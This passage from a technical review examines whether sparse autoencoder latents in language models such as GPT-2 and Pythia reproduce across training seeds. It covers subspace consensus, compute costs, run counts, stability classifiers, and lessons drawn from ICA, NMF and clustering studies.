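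*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) also uses optimal transport, but to measure the distance between two latents from the activations on which each is strongest. It then matches each latent only to its nearest neighbour, so it doesn't address splits.

### Active latents change with context

Activation comparisons work best if a latent responds to its concept regardless of the surrounding words. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether latents do this within single SAEs, rather than across seeds. They took sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five compatible adjectives to the noun. This typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Longer descriptions switched off more.

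TopK SAEs have to lose latents in this test, because any new active latent displaces another. But the main experiment used an SAE without a fixed limit on active latents, and the losses were similar across SAE types. Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations. Interference between overlapping directions was unlikely to account for losses of this size and pattern. Absorption could explain some of them, if a latent for yellow objects replaced a more general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern.

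Many of the lost latents remained in the model's computation. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, about 80% of these had fallen to near zero before the SAE applied its threshold, and few had become strongly negative, so a slightly different encoder or threshold might have kept some of them active.

If two seeds place these thresholds differently, matching latents could switch off in different sentences, making their activations less similar than their directions. Bolik and colleagues did not test this. Lim and colleagues found a median activation correlation of 0.90 for stable latents, which suggests that the effect is small for latents with good decoder matches, but it could be larger for the rest.

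### Subspaces that recur when their axes do not

Better matching cannot help if runs choose different axes for the same subspace, as ICA does with two Gaussian sources. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this in the decoder directions of unstable latents. They first measured how many dimensions the directions fill, using the effective rank. It starts from the singular values σₖ of the matrix of directions, which measure how far the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes:

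effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

Two singular values give an effective rank of 2 when they are equal. When their shares of the total are 0.9 and 0.1, the effective rank falls to 1.38, because the directions lie mostly along one axis.

Larger sets of latents tend to fill more dimensions, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of the same size. As a fraction of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the effective rank was 0.587 for latents with a reappearance probability of at most 0.01, 0.649 for those at or below 0.05, and about 0.80 for stable latents. Unstable latents therefore fill about 450 to 500 dimensions and stable ones about 620. The difference is clear, but even 450 dimensions is more than half the space and far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

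They then tested whether the subspace is the same in other runs. For a run a, they found the r dimensions that best capture its unstable latents. They projected the unstable latents of another run s onto these dimensions and measured how much of their squared length remained:

‖Pₐ Xₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

Here Xₛ holds the directions from run s, and Pₐ is the projection onto the subspace from run a. That subspace captured the latents of run s almost as well as run s's own best subspace did. This comparison with each run's own best subspace, over a range of r, is more convincing than a high value alone, because a random 450-dimensional subspace would already capture 59% of the squared length.

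Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, reached about 0.7. The score was nearly the same on a run not used in training. The regions where unstable latents lie therefore overlap considerably across runs, even though the latents themselves differ.

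Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace is enough to cause this by building synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 separate features almost perfectly every time. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions less well. However, the subspace they occupied was clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

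Different axes in a plane would not alone explain a figure as low as 0.25. If each run spread four or more latents evenly around the plane, every latent would have a partner within 45° in every other run and so pass the 0.7 cut-off. The latents in the synthetic runs must have bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane. The opposite error is also possible, because evenly spread latents could look perfectly stable even though their positions are arbitrary.

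The synthetic features also differ from Gaussian sources in that their 20 directions in the plane really exist, and Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them. They selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the SAE's reconstruction, and added back that latent's direction. If the SAE has the other features right, the remainder is the true feature plus some error. Clustering these remainders gave directions much closer to the true ones. The method requires the number of features in the plane, and retraining the encoder with the new directions held fixed did not improve explained variance. But the result shows that the data can contain information about individual directions that SAE training fails to use.

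Gerasimov and colleagues use a synthetic model to show that a shared subspace can produce the pattern, but they do not claim that all unstable latents in language models arise this way. Other causes could produce the pattern too.

### Taking a consensus over subspaces

Medians, which consensus NMF uses, give meaningless results for such latents. Suppose five runs each return one latent in the same plane, at angles of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Their average is zero. The median of the first coordinates is 0.31 and the median of the second is 0, so the median points towards 0°, the direction of the first run's latent. If we rotate the coordinate axes by 45° and leave the latents where they are, the median points towards 180° in the original coordinates. A centrotype would at least be a latent that some run learned, but all five are equally central, so the choice would be arbitrary.

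The plane itself is easy to recover. For each latent with direction d, form the matrix ddᵀ, which projects any vector onto d, and average these matrices over the runs. In this example, the average is

| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second axis | 0 | 0.5 |

with zeros for all dimensions outside the plane. The result has the same strength in every direction within the plane, so it identifies the plane and favours no axis. A consensus of this kind would keep stable latents as single directions and report unstable ones as subspaces.

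ICA already has a method for components that share a subspace, called independent subspace analysis. It divides the sources into small groups and requires independence only between groups, so sources in the same group may depend on each other. It then uses the total strength of each group, which doesn't change when the axes inside the group rotate. This fits a warning in Himberg and Hyvärinen's first description of ICASSO that the individual components are "simply not well-defined" if many local minima are equally good.

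For SAEs, the groups are hard to find. The unstable latents in GPT-2 fill 450 dimensions, too many to interpret as a single consensus component, so this space would have to be divided into smaller subspaces, each with its own meaning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe how SAEs can represent the many concepts that vary continuously along a curve or surface. A compact group of latents can span the whole shape, or many latents can each cover a small part of it. In both cases, they recommend searching for coherent groups of latents instead of single directions.

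In Mistral-7B, the months form a ring in activation space. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found that 12 latents of an ordinary SAE made the dominant contributions to this ring. They prove that when an SAE can activate fewer latents at once than a concept has dimensions, the number of latents it needs keeps growing as the permitted error shrinks. On a circle with one active latent at a time, keeping the error to at most 10% requires 32 evenly spaced directions, and keeping it to at most 5% requires 63. With two active latents, three directions at 120° can reconstruct every point exactly. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, they don't determine the starting angle of these directions, so it can differ between seeds.

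A conventional sparsity penalty can favour extra directions even when fewer are enough to reconstruct the data. Two perpendicular latents can reconstruct the point (1, 1) with an activation of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. Adding a latent along the diagonal lowers the penalty to about 1.41, because that latent can reconstruct the point alone with an activation of that size. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such directions lowers the penalised loss, though their proof doesn't cover TopK.

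Their alternative is to learn subspaces from the start. Each unit of their autoencoder is a small group of directions instead of a single direction, and the sparsity limit caps the number of active groups. A penalty also keeps the groups from having more dimensions than they need. Two groups dominated the representation of the months, and one of them contained the complete ring in calendar order. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, these autoencoders showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs, but they reconstructed activations less well in the GPT-2 comparisons with matched budgets.

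An autoencoder with less absorption may still learn different groups when trained with another seed. Researchers could test this by training it several times and comparing the projection matrices of its groups, which don't depend on the choice of axes within a group. Subspaces could still split between runs, for example if one run put the months in one group and another divided them between two.

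## How many runs are needed, and what do they cost?

Building a consensus over SAEs takes compute both to train the runs and to compare their latents. In practice, training takes far more compute, even though the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of latents. Training therefore limits how many runs researchers can use to judge which latents recur.

### The size of the comparison

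ICASSO and consensus NMF compare every pooled component with every other. Storing each similarity as a four-byte number gives tables of these sizes:

| Comparison | Entries in the table | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ICASSO's MEG test, 300 estimates | 90,000 | 0.4 megabytes |
| Consensus NMF simulation, 2,800 programs | 7.8 million | 31 megabytes |
| One SAE with 16,384 latents against another | 268 million | 1.1 gigabytes |
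| One SAE with 131,072 latents against another | 17 billion | 69 gigabytes |
| 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, all pooled | 2.5 trillion | 9.9 terabytes |

The last row is the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, whose 96 runs have 1.57 million decoder directions in total. The directions take up 4.8 gigabytes, so the table is about 2,000 times larger than they are. An H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many SAE researchers use for training, has 80 gigabytes of memory. That is just enough to hold the table for two SAEs with 131,072 latents, but the table for the 96 runs would fill more than 120 H100s.

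Calculating the entries is much easier than storing them. Each cosine between two GPT-2 directions takes 768 multiplications and about as many additions. A GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would compute all 2.5 trillion cosines in about 76 seconds.

The table is therefore the first thing to become too large, which rules out hierarchical clustering, because the usual algorithm keeps the whole table in memory to update the distances after every merge. Aalto University's documentation gives 2,000 estimates as the most that ICASSO's clustering can comfortably handle, and a single SAE with 16,384 latents has eight times as many. On current hardware, clustering one dictionary is still practical, but clustering 96 pooled runs is not. *Beyond SAEs* used complete linkage to find groups of near-duplicates within single dictionaries. Its CLIP dictionaries have 12,288 directions each,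 so each needs a table of only 0.6 gigabytes.

Exact one-to-one matching is limited by time rather than memory. In the worst case, the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, so a dictionary eight times as wide can take 512 times as long. The number of pairs to match also grows quickly with the number of runs. Paulo and Belrose matched all 36 pairs among their nine SAEs, but 96 runs would make 4,560 pairs.

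### Comparing without the full table

Researchers can avoid storing the full table by computing it in blocks. They compare two runs at a time, record the best match for each latent, and discard the block before starting the next. Each block for the GPT-2 SAEs takes 1.1 gigabytes. The best cosines for every latent across all pairs of the 96 runs take only 0.6 gigabytes, and researchers need nothing else to calculate reappearance probability.

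Comparing only one SAE, the anchor, with the other 95 reduces the work further, to 25.5 billion cosines, or about 1% of the full number. But only the anchor's latents get a score, and another anchor might give different results. Gerasimov and colleagues checked the effect of the anchor choice by repeating the measurement with five different anchors.

Most steps of consensus NMF also don't need the full table. The density filter uses only each component's nearest neighbours, about 29 for 96 runs with ρ at 0.3, and a blockwise search can find these without storing the whole table. K-means compares each direction with the cluster centres instead of with every other direction. With 16,384 centres, one pass takes about as many comparisons as using an anchor run. The overlapping and splitting of latents is therefore a more serious obstacle to using consensus NMF on SAEs than memory is.

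Even a blockwise search becomes slow for much wider dictionaries. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Matching two SAEs of that width would take about 256 trillion comparisons, and storing the full table would take a petabyte. The usual remedy is approximate nearest-neighbour search, which sorts the directions into regions beforehand and searches only the regions closest to each latent.

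This is faster, but it sometimes misses the best match, and every miss makes a latent look less stable. If a latent has a match in all 95 other runs and the search finds each one with a probability of 95%, it finds 90 matches on average, but a latent must have 91 to count as stable. If the misses are independent, slightly more than half of such latents would not be classified as stable. For 96 GPT-2 dictionaries, the exact search takes minutes, so there is little reason to accept these errors.

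### The cost of training

Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their 96 SAEs on 1 billion tokens, which would take roughly 400 to 1,000 GPU-hours in total at published training speeds. *Aligned Training* reports about 13 minutes on one H100 for 50 million tokens, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 3 hours for 300 million tokens and about 12 hours for 1.5 billion. The actual total could be lower, since GPT-2 is a small model. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), which also used 1 billion tokens per SAE, needed about 480 GPU-hours for the whole project, including preliminary experiments.

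The GPU time for a single run rises steeply with SAE size. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) trained one SAE on each of two language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using 64 latents per activation dimension. One SAE took 116 GPU-hours, and the other took 352 on an older GPU, the A100.

Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs also need more training tokens. For GPT-2, the number needed before the reconstruction error stops improving grows roughly as n^0.6, where n is the number of latents, so an SAE eight times as wide needs about 3.5 times as many tokens. If the compute per token is proportional to the width, the whole run takes about 28 times as much compute. They trained their largest SAE, split 512 ways across GPUs, on 40 billion tokens, but lacked the compute to continue until its error stopped improving.

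Repeatedly training the largest public SAE collections would take a lot of compute. The first Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, has over 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, according to Synced (2024). Training them took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024), so training the collection ten times would take about one and a half times as much compute as training that language model. Its successor was larger still. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters.

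Neither collection was designed for consensus. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first collection started from the same random seed. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists dictionaries with 16,000 to 1 million latents. It also includes extra seeds for selected layers, but only for one combination of width and sparsity.

Repeated runs can take less compute if they share activations, because much of the compute goes to running the language model that produces them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also trained small SAEs on synthetic data, which needs no language model, and training on 200 million examples took 20 to 30 minutes. Many seeds could train side by side on one stream of activations, or the activations could be saved and reused. For GPT-2, 1 billion activations take up about 3 terabytes. If every seed sees identical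 data, though, the runs test only algorithmic reliability. Letting each SAE skip a different random part of the stream would also test statistical reliability, with almost no extra compute.

Shortening the runs to fit in more of them is riskier. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that when compute is limited, reconstruction can seem to plateau while decoder directions from different seeds are hardly more similar than random ones. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues labelled as either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after 1 billion. Twenty runs of 50 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 1 billion, but their results would mostly reflect how undertrained the SAEs are.

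### What a few runs can show

Suppose a latent has a reappearance probability of p, and N other runs each give it an independent chance of a match. The share of runs with a match then estimates p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The chance that the latent has a match in every one of the N runs is pᴺ. The table gives this chance for three values of p, and the standard error for p = 0.75:

| Other runs | All match, p = 0.5 | All match, p = 0.75 | All match, p = 0.95 | Standard error, p = 0.75 |
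|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 90% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 6% | 32% | 81% | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.2% | 7.5% | 63% | 0.14 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 36% | 0.10 |
| 95 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.8% | 0.04 |

Requiring a latent to be found in every run therefore becomes a much stricter test as researchers add runs. With 95 other runs, almost all latents that have a 0.95 probability of being found in each run fail it. Requiring a fixed fraction of runs, such as the 95% that Gerasimov and colleagues use, makes studies with different numbers of runs easier to compare.

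Even a threshold set as a fixed fraction of runs is less reliable with fewer runs. Gerasimov and colleagues used 21 SAEs per layer to compare the layers of GPT-2, so a stable latent needed a match in at least 19 of the 20 other runs. A latent with a 0.9 probability of a match in each run would pass this test 39% of the time, but would meet the same fraction only 3% of the time with 95 other runs.

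Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. For a latent with p = 0.75, a standard error of 0.05 takes 75 other runs, and 0.02 takes 469. Most latents in the GPT-2 experiment don't need this much precision, because their p is near 0 or 1. Four other runs are enough to tell these two groups apart. A latent with p = 0.95 has a 98.6% chance of a match in at least three of the four, while a latent with p = 0.05 has a 0.05% chance. Only the latents in between, 38% of the dictionary in that experiment, need many runs.

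An average over the whole dictionary needs fewer runs than a score for each latent, but its precision is easy to overstate because the pairs of runs being compared overlap. Five runs make ten pairs, and each run is in four of them, so one unusual run affects 40% of the comparisons. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats statistics from pairs of seeds as dependent.

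More runs also reveal latents that earlier runs missed, though with diminishing returns. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, the share of latents found in only one run fell from 58% with two SAEs to about 35% with nine. They averaged this share over every possible subset of the nine SAEs and found that a power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would remain unique to one run however many runs were added, but nine runs are limited evidence for what would happen with hundreds.

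### How many runs a pool needs

Gerasimov and colleagues also varied the number of runs used to build their pooled SAE, which consists of the latents most likely to reappear. The share of unstable latents fell as they added runs, and a modest number of runs was enough for stable latents to dominate. They show the distribution of reappearance probabilities for pools from 4, 10 and 96 runs, and the selected latents were already concentrated at high probabilities with 4 runs.

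A rough calculation suggests why so few runs are enough. In the main experiment, each SAE had about 8,550 stable latents, 1,600 unstable ones and 6,230 intermediate ones. The intermediate latents reappeared with an average probability of about 0.6. If every one had exactly this probability, each run would draw its 6,230 from a pool of about 6,230 / 0.6, or 10,400.

With two source runs, about 3,700 of these intermediate latents would appear in both (10,400 × 0.6²). Adding the stable latents gives about 12,200, so latents found only once, many of them unstable, would have to fill some 4,000 of the dictionary's 16,384 places. With four source runs, about 8,500 intermediate latents would appear at least twice. Adding the stable latents gives about 17,000, enough to fill the dictionary without any found only once.

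Further runs would mainly help rank the intermediate latents more accurately. They would also add rare latents, but the selection discards most of those. Four to ten runs therefore seem reasonable for a pool of this kind, at least for SAEs as reproducible as these. If most latents were unstable, as with wider SAEs or shorter training, the same calculation would give a larger number.

### Predicting stability from one run

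Lim and colleagues tried to avoid repeated training by using a classifier to predict, from a single SAE, which latents would recur. In their Pythia-70m SAEs, which have 8,192 latents each, they labelled a latent unstable if it had no match in either of the other two runs, and left out those with a match in only one. They also left out latents that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising dead latents.

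For each remaining latent, they calculated six statistics from its own run:

- activation frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active
- mean activation, its average strength when active
- neighbour crowding, the mean cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the ten nearest directions in the same SAE
- reconstruction contribution, how much the error grows on those tokens when it is removed
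- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias, a learned offset that affects how easily it activates

Lim and colleagues used logistic regression to combine these six statistics into one score. They measured its quality by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With k = 64 and 1 billion training tokens, the six statistics together reached 0.869, while activation frequency alone reached 0.610. Paulo and Belrose's results help explain why frequency is a weak guide. Their most frequently active latents recurred in every run, but many latents found in only one run were active more often than the average shared one.

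Neighbour crowding was the best single predictor, with an AUROC of 0.816, followed by reconstruction contribution (0.802) and mean activation (0.780). The statistics overlap substantially, so removing crowding from the full set lowered the AUROC by only 0.032, slightly less than removing mean activation did.

Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for different axes. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run has to represent, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting values.

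The activations are evidence against a less interesting explanation, that crowded regions offer more chances of a match. If another run also has many directions in the same region, one of them may pass the 0.7 cut-off without being the same latent. But in the most crowded tenth of the stable latents, activations correlated at 0.95 with those of the match in another run, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. When Lim and colleagues required activations to agree as well as directions, the AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.872.

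Leaving out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs makes the task easier, since these are the hardest to classify. The score is therefore better at distinguishing latents that matched in both runs from those that matched in neither than at estimating the probability that a latent will reappear. Its AUROC also fell to 0.708 at k = 256, where few latents were stable.

Automatic descriptions of latents also carry some information about stability. Gerasimov and colleagues gave 100 descriptions to GPT-5, half from stable latents and half from unstable ones, labelled 0 or 1 with no explanation. GPT-5 then classified 88 of 100 new descriptions correctly. This method also needs labelled examples from repeated runs before it can be used on a single run.

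A classifier's usefulness depends on whether it works beyond the SAEs that supplied its labels. Lim and colleagues' classifier transferred well within the Pythia family. Trained on Pythia-70m and applied to Pythia-410m, it reached an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.831 for a classifier trained on the larger model's own labels. On GPT-2, it reached 0.772 against 0.823, but only after they rescaled each statistic to the range found in GPT-2. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m and outweighed the other five statistics. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs, with one layer per model.

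Transfer was weakest between training budgets. A classifier trained on SAEs that had seen 50 million tokens reached 0.937 on those SAEs, but at most 0.697 on the same SAEs after 1 billion tokens. Researchers therefore can't save much by taking the labels from short runs. They need at least one set of fully trained repeats, which they can then use to score other SAEs trained similarly.

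## Does a reproducible component correspond to something real?

Suppose a researcher finds the same inflammation program in 190 of 200 NMF runs and calls it reproducible. That could mean that the algorithm returns the program from most starting points, that it would also return it from new data, such as tumours from another hospital, or that the program reflects a cause in the system under study, here inflammation, rather than a quirk of how the laboratory prepared its samples. Rerunning with new seeds tests only the first of these. A program that recurs across seeds may not recur in new data, and even if it does, its cause may not be the one the researcher gives it.

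Researchers in the older fields test these claims separately. Kairov and colleagues, for example, measured the reproducibility of their tumour components across repeated runs, across different numbers of components, and across independent data sets. Most research on SAEs has measured reproducibility only across repeated runs.

### Stable groups in data without groups

Repeated clustering can give stable results even if the data contain no groups. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) showed this with simulated samples drawn from a single cloud, so the correct number of groups was one. They tested a method that clusters many resampled versions of the data, and the NMF method of Brunet and colleagues. Both record how often each pair of samples ends up in the same group. With resampling, the groups looked more stable as their number increased, so the score was best at ten, the largest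 number tried. The NMF score was best at two, the smallest number tried.

Suppose people's heights follow a single bell curve, and a researcher uses k-means to divide 400 people into two groups. The best dividing line is always near the average height. A second sample of 400 people moves the line a little, but the two divisions disagree on only about 4% of people on average. The "short" and "tall" groups are highly reproducible, although no gap in height separates them.

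M3C deals with this by simulating data that have no groups but have the same correlations between genes as the real data. It repeats the simulation many times to calculate a p-value, which estimates how often such data would look at least as stable as the real data. John and colleagues applied it to seven published data sets in which researchers had reported subtypes of a disease. Two of them, on lupus and breast cancer, showed no significant evidence of any groups, although the original studies had reported seven subtypes in each. The lowest p-value at any number of groups was 0.15 for lupus and 0.27 for breast cancer. M3C found significant groups in the other five data sets, but it found the same number as the original study in only one.

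A high p-value doesn't prove there are no subtypes, since the data may be too few or too noisy to show them. M3C also tests for groups of patients rather than for components. Its simulated data keep the correlations between genes, so a gene program that varies smoothly from patient to patient could be real and still produce no groups. A null test for components has to remove the structure that the components are supposed to capture.

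### Agreement on the wrong answer

An algorithm can also misrepresent real structure in the same way every time. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) gives a simple example in which the data contain three groups, two of them close together, and a researcher runs k-means with two clusters. Merging the two close groups gives a much lower error than any other division, so with a reasonable amount of data, a version of k-means that always finds the best solution will merge them every time. The result can be just as stable with too many clusters. If the data contain one large group and one small one, the same algorithm run with three clusters will always split the large one.

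Results vary between runs only if two different solutions score about equally well on the algorithm's objective, as they would if it had to split three equally distant groups into two clusters. Stability therefore shows that one solution scores clearly better than the others, but that solution may be wrong. If it is, collecting more data would make the runs agree on it more closely.

Absorption could cause this problem in SAEs. If training favours absorption, most seeds could produce a country latent that stays inactive on "France". That latent would have a reappearance probability near 1, and running more seeds would not reveal that it misses France.

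### Do the components recur in other people?

A component can be stable within one data set and still match poorly in another. *Functional Network Overlap as Revealed by fMRI Using sICA* reports ICASSO results for four sets of brain scans. Most components had a quality index above 0.8, and only one to six in each data set scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers then matched 42 components identified as brain networks in one data set to components from the other three. For 13 of the 42, at least one of the correlations among the matched components was below 0.5.

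Researchers usually judge such matches by a conventional cut-off, such as 0.5. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, derive one from the data instead. They run ICA separately on each person and correlate each person's components with everyone else's. Their null hypothesis is that ICA has returned an arbitrary rotation of the true components and that people share no brain patterns, so any similarity between people is due to chance.

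If γ is the correlation between two components from different people, then under the null hypothesis γ² approximately follows a beta distribution with parameters ½ and β, where

β = ½ (1/mean(γ²) − 1)

The mean covers all pairs of components from different people. Rotating the components doesn't change the sum of the squared correlations, so Hyvärinen and Ramkumar can calculate β from the real components without simulating rotations. For instance, if the mean of γ² is 0.005, a typical chance correlation is about 0.07.

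The test also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Ten people with 48 components each give 2,160 candidate matches, counting only each component's best match in another person. To keep the chance of even one false cluster at 5%, each match that starts a cluster needs a p-value below 0.05/2,160, or about 0.00002. In the example with a mean of 0.005, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Smoother brain maps would need a higher cut-off because they resemble each other more by chance. Adding a component to an existing cluster requires less evidence, because a false member does less harm than a false cluster.

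Hyvärinen and Ramkumar applied the test to scans of ten people at rest. They used a strict rule that requires a new member to match every existing member of its cluster. Under this rule, 149 of the 480 components (31%) joined a cluster. The 36 clusters averaged about four people each, and components hardly ever appeared in more than half of the people. Extracting 75 components per person raised the share that joined a cluster to 49%.

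These figures are much lower than one would expect from ICASSO scores, but they don't mean two thirds of the components are spurious. People's brains may really differ. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar also suggest that each ICA run returns only some of the components it could have found, so two people can share a pattern that only one of their runs found. Finding a consensus within each person before comparing people might recover some of these matches.

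Recurrence across people doesn't establish that a component reflects brain activity. The test doesn't distinguish artifacts from brain activity, and Hyvärinen and Ramkumar note that artifacts sometimes form consistent clusters. The digital watch artifact in ICASSO's MEG test would presumably form one too if it appeared in every person's recording.

### Do they recur in other tumours?

Geneticists can compare many independent data sets for the same disease. In *Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes*, Cantini, Kairov and colleagues (2019) used 14 data sets from colorectal tumours, 8 from breast tumours and 4 from ovarian tumours. They decomposed each data set separately with PCA, NMF and ICA, and linked two components from different data sets if each was the other's best match. One version of ICA used many runs and prioritized stable components,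 as ICASSO does.

Stabilised ICA did best. In the colorectal data, it left 65 components without a link to any other data set, compared with 129 for NMF and 173 for PCA. It also produced 2,900 links, about 1,000 more than the other methods. A method that analyses all the data sets together to maximise the correlations between them produced 3,730, so stabilised ICA came fairly close while analysing each data set separately. This is good evidence that pooling runs can make components more reproducible in new data, because one of the alternatives was the same ICA without the stabilisation. The comparison doesn't show whether ICA is better than consensus NMF, because Cantini and colleagues did not pool NMF components across runs.

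The number of links is a weaker measure than it seems, because the rule has no minimum correlation. If two data sets had 100 components each and the similarities between them were random, each similarity would have a 1 in 199 chance of being the highest in both its row and its column. About 50 of the 10,000 pairs would therefore be each other's best match and so be linked, even though none of the components were related. In the ovarian data, where the same 418 tumours were measured with four technologies, the linked components had an average correlation of only 0.40.

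The pattern of the links is more convincing. When a component from data set A matches one from B, which matches one from C, the components from A and C should also match if all three reflect a real common program. Random links would rarely form such triangles. In the colorectal data, stabilised ICA clearly scored highest for this kind of clustering.

Cantini and colleagues also checked the components against what they knew about the patients. In one colorectal data set, stabilised ICA found exactly one component strongly associated with each of three factors: the patient's sex, how fast the tumour cells were dividing, and how much connective tissue the sample contained. NMF spread these factors over several components. The first principal component mixed cell division with connective tissue.

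One of the groups that recurred across the colorectal data sets reflected GC-content, the proportion of the letters G and C in a gene's sequence. Cantini and colleagues classify it as a technical factor because it comes from the measurement and not from the tumour. It recurred even though the data sets came from different patients and measuring platforms, and recognizing it as an artifact required outside knowledge of how the technology works.

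### What SAE researchers have tested so far

The main studies of SAE reproducibility train every run on the same text in the same order, so they don't include even a bootstrap. Lim and colleagues list the fixed order as a main limitation of their study.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether stable latents reappear in new data. They trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 and checked whether each latent had a match with a similar decoder direction in the next layer. Stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have one. This is a stronger test than rerunning with a new seed, because the next layer's SAE was trained on different activations. It is weaker than a test on different text, because each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to the previous activations, so much of their content carries over.

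### Removing stable and unstable latents

To test what latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 and measured how much variance the remaining latents explained. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. At these rates, the unstable sets were active about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable sets. Removing the unstable sets still reduced explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable sets reduced it much more.

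They then replaced GPT-2's activations with these incomplete reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted the next token. As before, removing many unstable latents did modest damage, and removing far fewer stable latents did substantially more.

The result for explained variance is partly expected. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so most runs tend to learn a latent that greatly reduces the error. The effect on GPT-2's predictions is more informative, because SAE training doesn't use those predictions. The two measures are still related, since poorer reconstruction usually makes the predictions worse too.

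Both measures are averages over all tokens, so they are insensitive to rare latents. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the prediction loss on those tokens by 1, which is a large effect, the average loss rises by only 0.0001. It would be more informative to measure the effect of removing each latent only on the tokens where it is active, and then compare stable with unstable latents.

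### Good explanations from an untrained model

Stable latents are also easier to explain. Gerasimov and colleagues tested each latent's automatic description on 14 new passages, and descriptions of stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect score as descriptions of unstable ones.

The descriptions also differed in kind. Among latents with reasonably good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tro", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

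A good description is not enough to show that a latent reflects something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of latents, then tested whether the descriptions could be used to tell if marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In many settings, scores were similar for the random and trained models, though the difference was larger for the smallest models.

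As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. The scores fell to near chance, which suggests that the random models scored well because they preserve the identity of each token. Most latents from the random models did respond to just one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts.

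Seed stability distinguished trained from random models. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, but descriptions could still score highly. The random model serves as a control for SAEs, as the simulated data do in M3C.

The unstable latents may still correspond to something real. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and even random weights give each token its own direction. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has too few for every token, so different seeds might cover different tokens. Each latent would then track something real in the text but not reappear in most other runs.

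### Latents that only one run finds

Paulo and Belrose tested the descriptions of latents that had no counterpart in other runs, using 100 passages that activated each latent and 100 that did not. The average score for a whole dictionary was 0.72. Latents that appeared in more of their nine SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those that appeared in only one also scored high.

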